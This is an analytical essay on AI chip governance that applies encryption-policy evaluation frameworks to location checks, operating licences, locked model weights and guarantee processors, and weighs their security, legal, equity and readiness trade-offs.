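Nobody appears to have published work applying either encryption framework to AI chips or model weights. The Carnegie Endowment's group wrote that others could and should adapt its principles, but it was referring to other parts of the encryption debate. Writers on AI have mostly used encryption as a warning or a parallel. National Law Review retells the Clipper story to explain government pressure on AI companies, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares the encryption disputes of the 1990s with today's controls on access to advanced AI. The closest match, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), applies concerns from the encryption debate to AI assistants that process private messages, but not to chips.

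### The four designs side by side

The answers below apply the two frameworks to the designs and are not published findings. Most of Carnegie's principles overlap with Q1 to Q8, so the last four rows cover only what Carnegie adds. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing.

| Test | Location checks | Operating licences | Locked weights | Guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, effectiveness | Produce cheap leads on missing chips, but don't show who uses the others. Unknown: how much smuggling they would deter | Shorten the useful life of a diverted chip, but only after someone finds out about it. Unknown: the cost of breaking the firmware version | Can protect one model from theft, but not control abilities that open models share. Unknown: resistance to an intelligence service | Could confirm that a declared model stayed under a limit. Unknown: whether a finished device would withstand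 a state |
| Q2, security | A stolen chip key lets a thief lie about one chip. The register of owners is a bigger target | Expose no data, but an outage or a lost key stops working chips | Better than readable weights, unless one body stores every developer's keys | The processor reads all its chip's work and could leak a key |
| Q3, rights | Little effect while the check reveals only a region | A refusal can cut off a data centre's innocent customers | The developer's lock can also hide users' data. A regulator with the keys could block publication | Companies may have to answer a rival state's questions, and an update could add more |
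| Q4, commerce | Could lose sales or open them. Unknown: how buyers with a free choice would react | Even allies may avoid chips that another state can stop. Unknown: how many | Companies already sell the developer-held version | Enclosures complicate cooling and repairs. Unknown: the loss of speed |
| Q5, cost | Servers are cheap, and owners pay for record-keeping. Unknown: the cost of following up leads | Need a renewal service that almost never fails. Unknown: its price | Developers pay willingly to protect their own models. Unknown: the cost of a public key service | Need new hardware, supervised factories and inspections. Unknown: the total |
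| Q6, law | Foreign data laws may forbid the reports | Unclear whether refusing a renewal counts as taking property | A contract is enough for the developer's lock. A regulator's veto needs a statute | Needs a treaty, and domestic law to protect companies |
| Q7, international effects | Gave China's regulator a justification for its complaint | Let the key holder stop data centres abroad | Do nothing about models that foreign developers publish | Need both rivals' consent and help from third countries |
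| Q8, oversight | A successful fake looks like an honest chip, so inspectors must also visit sites that pass | Owners report wrongful refusals, but nobody reports forged licences | The key service can log each release, but not copies made after a theft | A defeated device keeps issuing valid statements |
| Demonstrated problem | Yes, although the number of smuggled chips is uncertain | Yes, for diverted chips | A theft would be permanent. Unknown: how often thieves succeed | No agreement yet exists for the devices to verify |
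| Equity | The burden falls on buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion | The same, with a heavier penalty | A large developer can use its own model while others wait for permission | Small states may have to accept rules they cannot veto |
| Specificity | Good for single chips, but all depend on shared certificates and landmarks | One signing key can serve every chip | One stolen key exposes a whole model | One broken device exposes data from devices that send to it |
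| Notice to those affected | The Chip Security Act doesn't require it | Automatic, because the chip stops | A customer notices a refusal at the next restart, but a developer may never notice a theft | The owner sees each statement before it leaves |

Most of the missing evidence on location checks concerns how smugglers, buyers and officials would behave, and a trial could supply much of it within a year or two. Engineers still have to establish whether guarantee processors work at all.

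### Tests that carry over unchanged

Q4 to Q8 and Carnegie's principle of transparency, evaluation and oversight need no rewording. They concern commerce, cost, law, foreign reactions and supervision, which matter for any technology that a government wants built into a product. Only the evidence changes. For Q4, the evidence is the share of demand that non-US suppliers could meet rather than a count of products.

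Q7 matters more here than it did for encryption, because most chip mechanisms are meant for use abroad. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. A mechanism that makes strict controls easier to enforce could therefore succeed on Q1 but still do badly on Q7.

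### Tests that need new wording

The remaining tests mention plaintext, police or warrants, or assume them. Each can keep its purpose with different wording.

| Test | Wording for AI controls |
|---|---|
| Q1, effectiveness | How far does the mechanism achieve its stated objective, and how far does that serve the policy behind it? |
| Q2, security | How does it change the secrecy of data, the accuracy of what chips report, and the availability of computing power? |
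| Q3, rights | What could an outsider learn about owners, their customers and competing developers, or deny to them? |
| Utility | Has someone shown that the problem exists? If the harm has not happened yet, what evidence would justify a mandate? |
| Equity | Does the burden fall mainly on the buyers, researchers or countries with the least say in the rules? |
| Focus | How many owners who have broken no rule carry a new risk or cost, and how large is it? |
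| Authorization | Who must approve an action against an owner, and can the owner contest it before it takes effect? |
| Limitation | Which grounds for action does the law list, and who can add to them? |
| Auditability | Does each use leave a record, and do the owner and any affected customers learn of it? |

Q1 now has two parts because a mechanism can work while the policy fails. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That could be true even if location checks found every smuggled chip. In the encryption debate, there were fewer steps between the mechanism, which let police read a phone, and the goal of solving the case.

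Utility is harder to show for AI because some mechanisms are meant to prevent disasters that have not occurred. In the encryption debate, police could point to phones they could not unlock. Supporters of controls on chip diversion can also point to existing cases, but supporters of a treaty limit on training cannot. O'Gara and colleagues reply that hardware takes so long to develop that research cannot wait for the harm, and that researchers should give governments tools they can choose whether to use. That is a good reason to fund prototypes but a much weaker reason to require the tools in every chip, since a mandate imposes burdens whether or not the danger appears.

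Carnegie's equity principle was about disparities in policing. The nearest equivalent for chips is inequality between countries and between large and small developers. Ansari relays a concern from Lehdonvirta and colleagues about countries in the "Compute South", which are less able to shape how AI develops, and those in the "Compute Desert", which have little prospect of influencing it through chip controls. Chip-making states would write the rules for both groups. The original principle still applies if a government uses these mechanisms against minorities at home, but none of the four designs targets individuals as a phone search does.

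A warrant suits only some of these mechanisms. A location check covers every exported chip all the time, so a judge could not name a suspect in advance. It is closer to registering a vehicle than to searching one, and a general law with a clear purpose should be enough. The decision to refuse a licence, or a key to a model's weights, needs an individual hearing because it singles out one owner and does real damage.

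The privacy at stake under Q3 is partly commercial. O'Gara and colleagues worry that a mechanism that leaked developers' secrets could spread breakthroughs to competitors and speed up a race in which everyone takes less care. Even the fear of leaks could have this effect. If they are right, protecting laboratories' secrets from each other also protects the public, which gives Q3 a safety purpose it didn't have for phones. Government and military users raise a further problem, because exempting their chips would leave a gap in a treaty, while including them would create a target for spies.

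The focus principle is easier to meet for the general public and harder for chip owners. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule for those chips alone would not affect anyone's phone, but almost every chip owner it covered would be innocent.

### Tests that fit only some designs

Part of Q3 is whether investigators see only the content that a court order covers. This test applies directly to guarantee processors, and to locked weights if a public body holds the keys. It hardly applies to location checks or licences unless they start collecting data about the chip's work.

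Carnegie's ban on master keys also needs to be applied to AI controls with care. A key that signs licences for every chip is a master key in the sense that one theft affects all the chips, but it doesn't unlock any data. Taken literally, the ban would rule out any licensing scheme with a single issuer, even though it is meant to protect the data on phones. Petrie's suggestion of a different key for each batch of chips is a fair compromise. For locked weights, the ban should stay as it is, because a stolen key would reveal the weights.

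Six of Carnegie's nine use cases transfer with little change: remote hackers, a suspect who disables the mechanism, a compromised supply chain, insiders, technology competition and repressive regimes. The suspect who disables the mechanism becomes the ordinary case, since evasion is the main thing a smuggler's customer wants. The border search and the marriage dispute have no close equivalent for machines in data centres. In the local-policing case, a method spreads from the FBI to agencies with fewer safeguards. The equivalent for chips is a requirement that spreads to other governments. If the United States can require a location check or an off-switch in chips it exports, other countries that make chips can require the same in theirs.

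### Whether a mechanism necessarily weakens security

The National Academies committee's statement that exceptional access necessarily weakens security is almost true by definition for encryption. Encryption is meant to keep out everyone except the key holder, and even a flawless exceptional access system would let someone else read each message.

A location check doesn't let anyone else read the owner's data. Its code may contain a flaw, as any code may, but a flawless check would leave the data as secure as before. The Center for AI Safety argues that the check can use the attestation channels that Nvidia's customers already use and needs no new hardware. The added risk is probably small on a server that is already connected and attests its state.

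The argument is much weaker for data centres that operators keep offline. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers want to disconnect their systems for security, but a location check based on a timed reply needs some outside connection. The check would certainly weaken security at these sites, which have the most to protect. Audits or inventories avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep them in the Chip Security Act.

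The "necessarily weakens" criterion does apply to operating licences, because a licensed chip in perfect condition can stop for lack of a signature, which cannot happen to an ordinary chip. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, correctly observes that Clipper compromised confidentiality, whereas a kill switch threatens availability, meaning that a system works when people need it. The bill it criticises, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the US cybersecurity agency CISA order leading AI laboratories to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The article also says that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch in chips, but the June text does not.

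A developer's lock on its own weights makes them more secret, so the committee's statement does not hold for secrecy. The lock still reduces availability somewhat, because a developer that destroyed its readable copy and then lost the key would lose the model. Guarantee processors come closest to the encryption case because they add a reader, although it sits inside a sealed enclosure and is supposed to release only short statements.

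*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* describes a recurring worry in the encryption debate about large-scale abuse that is hard to detect. Abusing a licensing key to stop chips could do enormous harm, but everyone would notice. If someone copied the keys to every laboratory's models, the harm could be just as large and might stay hidden for years. Evaluators should therefore replace the committee's general statement with the narrower one that every mechanism adds something that can fail, and that the designer must say whether a failure would reveal data, falsify a report or stop a machine.

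### Carnegie's narrowing rewritten for chips

Carnegie's group made its debate manageable by choosing one kind of access and setting the others aside. A similar series of choices works for chips:

1. Report rather than restrict. A mistaken report leads to a question or a visit, while a mistaken restriction stops a machine. CSIS noted that an early draft of the Chip Security Act put off throttling and detailed monitoring until after a feasibility study, which is much the same choice.
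2. A property of the chip rather than the content of its work. Identity and location are properties. Usage data is a borderline case, because it can reveal a lot without including any content. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. The choice should depend on what an outsider could infer, not only on what the mechanism reads.
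3. A fixed purpose rather than an updatable one. The code itself must remain repairable. Ansari points out that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, owners have to replace the hardware. The safest mechanism is therefore one that has no access to the chip's work, whatever an update does.
4. Remote for reports, local for everything else. Carnegie wanted the police to need the phone in hand, because an attacker could automate a remote method. Applied strictly to chips, that rule would allow only inspections. A remote report of a rough location is tolerable because an attacker who automated it would learn little. Reading content or stopping a chip should require someone on site.
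5. One chip rather than many. Each chip should have its own key, and no single act or failure should affect the whole fleet. Operating licences do badly here because an issuer that does nothing eventually stops every chip.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips under an export licence, and a certified organisation pings each chip once a week. One week, 400 chips don't reply. The company says a cooling system failed. Inspectors visit, count the chips and either confirm the story or open an investigation. Nobody has read a customer's data, and no chip has stopped because of the check.

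That is roughly the ping-based option in the Chip Security Act. Debating this case gives people who disagree about chip controls the best chance of arguing about the same thing. As with Carnegie's locked phone, choosing it doesn't establish that the method works. The exercise can leave out a developer that locks its own weights, because no outsider gains any control.

The narrowing is a bigger loss for chips than it was for phones. Carnegie set aside encrypted messages but kept locked phones, the problem the police raised most often. The choices above set aside treaty verification and control over dangerous models, which are the main reasons many supporters want chip mechanisms. Those supporters would learn little from an agreement on location checks about whether these larger aims are achievable.

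### Candidate additions

Seven features of the AI cases look as if they might need criteria of their own. Five of them do.

The owner of an AI chip is often the adversary and keeps the chip, whereas police usually have a phone in hand by the time they want it unlocked. O'Gara and colleagues note that most chip security protects the user from others, but a monitoring mechanism has to treat the user as a possible attacker. They distinguish attackers who avoid both expense and discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care about being discovered. A Chinese company with smuggled chips may be in the last group, since no US inspector will visit.

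This affects how strong the hardware must be. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for guarantee processors, argued that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around them. Ansari sets a lower standard, hardware that reveals tampering, on the assumption that even a state cannot economically edit thousands of chips one by one. That standard does not protect an off-switch in a smuggled chip that nobody will inspect, where only the cost of the attack matters. Tools for attacking a chip by measuring its power use or disturbing its voltage are already on sale, and Ansari doubts that Petrie's small security blocks leave enough room for defences against such attacks.

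Chips without the mechanism are already in use. Encryption had a similar problem with non-compliant products, but people can copy software forever, while chips wear out or become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues assume that chips last around three years. Coverage can therefore improve as chips are replaced, if manufacturers start soon enough. New on-chip mechanisms could take up to eight years to become widespread. Governments could insist on them while chip-making is concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

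A mechanism may check one fact when the rule depends on another. For example, when computing is rented, the chip and its user can be in different places. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists a Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act as separate proposals, which suggests that lawmakers see two problems. Customers can also spread their work over several providers. Ansari describes a RAND model in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 smaller runs, so that no single provider would see anything unusual.

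Numerical limits go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to Ansari, the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, if a limit matched today's largest model, the largest model in 20 months would use ten times the limit. Capable models can also stay under a limit as algorithms improve, or if a developer uses a large, unreleased "teacher" model to train a smaller one. Q1 already covers whether a technology will keep working, but exceptional access had no number that needed regular revision. This added question is needed only for designs that enforce or verify a numerical limit.

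Whoever controls the keys gains power even without misusing them. Carnegie's repressive-regime case covers a government that ignores legal process, but a government that follows its own law could still get concessions from a country whose data centres it can shut down. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a June 2026 directive restricted access to a service that was already running. It advises states that produce AI to study why Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system despite decades of alliance with Washington. A company that runs an online service can already cut off a customer, so a chip mechanism adds the most power where the customer owns the machines.

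Sharing the keys reduces this power but does not remove it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens joint control to distributing a veto. Petrie and colleagues would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set a guarantee processor's rules. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one signatory fails to respond.

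The other two candidates are real concerns, but the reworded tests already cover them. Wrongful shutdown belongs under Q2 once "security" includes availability. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt a large cluster. If each tamper-proof enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster with 20,000 enclosures would average more than five a day. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or infrastructure operators lacked a safe backup. Both points are good reasons to answer Q2 in detail.

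Encryption policy also faces harms that are too rare or too severe to learn from by trial. The theft of a central store of phone keys, for example, would be rare and disastrous, and no short trial would reveal its likelihood. Chip smuggling, in contrast, happens often enough for officials to learn from each failure. AI differs in that the harm a mechanism would prevent may never have occurred, which the reworded utility test covers.

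| Addition | Question for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| An owner who is the adversary | What would it cost the most capable owner, per chip and for a whole fleet, to defeat the mechanism, and would anyone find out? |
| Unmodified chips | What share of computing power will the mechanism cover in each of the next five years, and could the rest do what the rule forbids? |
| Rented computing | Does the rule depend on where a chip is, who owns it or who uses it, and does the mechanism check the same thing? |
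| Outdated limits | Who can change the limit, how quickly, and what evidence must they publish? |
| Power over others | Who could stop or change other people's chips by acting alone, or by refusing to act, and what could they demand in return? |

### Criteria written for AI hardware

Specialists in AI hardware have produced their own criteria, which are stronger on engineering and weaker on legal process. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield base their case for governing computing power on features of the chips themselves, which Ansari sums up as three properties: large-scale computing is detectable because it uses a lot of power, excludable because governments can restrict access to chips, and quantifiable because people can count operations. These properties show whether chips are suitable to control, before anyone chooses a mechanism. Encryption software has none of them to the same degree, which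 helps explain why the National Academies committee could say so little about how many criminals would switch products.

These properties may not last. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Leading models are far larger, and it is unclear whether this method can work at that scale. If it can, large training runs will be harder for officials to detect. An evaluator should therefore recheck these properties whenever a mechanism comes up for review.

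O'Gara and colleagues, who include Gabriel Kulp of RAND, list the main obstacles as physical tampering, privacy, delay, disruption, cost and adaptability to new chip designs. Most of these fall under Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q5. Adaptability is a useful addition to Q4 because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have projects to design their own chips. A rule built around Nvidia's features could favour Nvidia or leave the other companies' chips outside the scheme. RAND warned in its own hardware study, which Ansari quotes, that existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". This supports covering the hostile owner in a separate question.

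However, O'Gara and colleagues say only that who should issue operating licences is "primarily a policy question, not a technical question". The encryption frameworks are much more useful here, because their criteria of authorization, limitation and notice directly address that choice.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates software location checks as near-term, and hardware off-switches, guarantee processors and secure enclaves strong enough for governance as requiring research and development. It also distinguishes between commercial evaders, well-resourced groups and states, and considers how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty or industry self-regulation.

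Neither encryption framework has a separate test of readiness, and the AI cases show why they need one. Supporters discuss an existing software check and a proposed enclosure in the same terms, so a reader can easily miss that the enclosure has not been built. A sixth added question should be whether anyone has built the mechanism and tested it against the kind of attacker it must resist. Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature mechanisms rather than pass laws that assume they exist. That advice would also have applied to several proposals for exceptional access.

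The taxonomy also provides a better baseline for comparison than doing nothing. Most of the mechanisms it rates as deployable are administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, inspections and the power to suspend a customer's account. Carnegie's group similarly wanted encryption proposals judged alongside the other ways police obtain evidence. A chip mechanism should therefore have to work better than adding inspectors and tightening customer checks.

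The taxonomy has clear gaps as a set of criteria. The ratings rest on one author's reading of the literature, not a formal survey of experts, and they leave out economic cost and who would support each mechanism. Ansari discusses surveillance, sovereignty and abuse by regulators at length, but treats them as objections to manage rather than tests a design could fail. Someone who used only the taxonomy could establish that an off-switch was feasible and suited to a treaty without asking whether the owner could appeal its use.

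Readiness is the best criterion for an evaluator to start with, because most of the other questions can't be answered about a guarantee processor that hasn't been built, much as they couldn't be for Ozzie's phone design. But evaluators should ask the legal questions before there is a prototype. If engineers know that an owner must have a hearing before a chip stops working, they can design a licence with a long enough grace period. Adding the grace period after the chips are on sale could be impossible.
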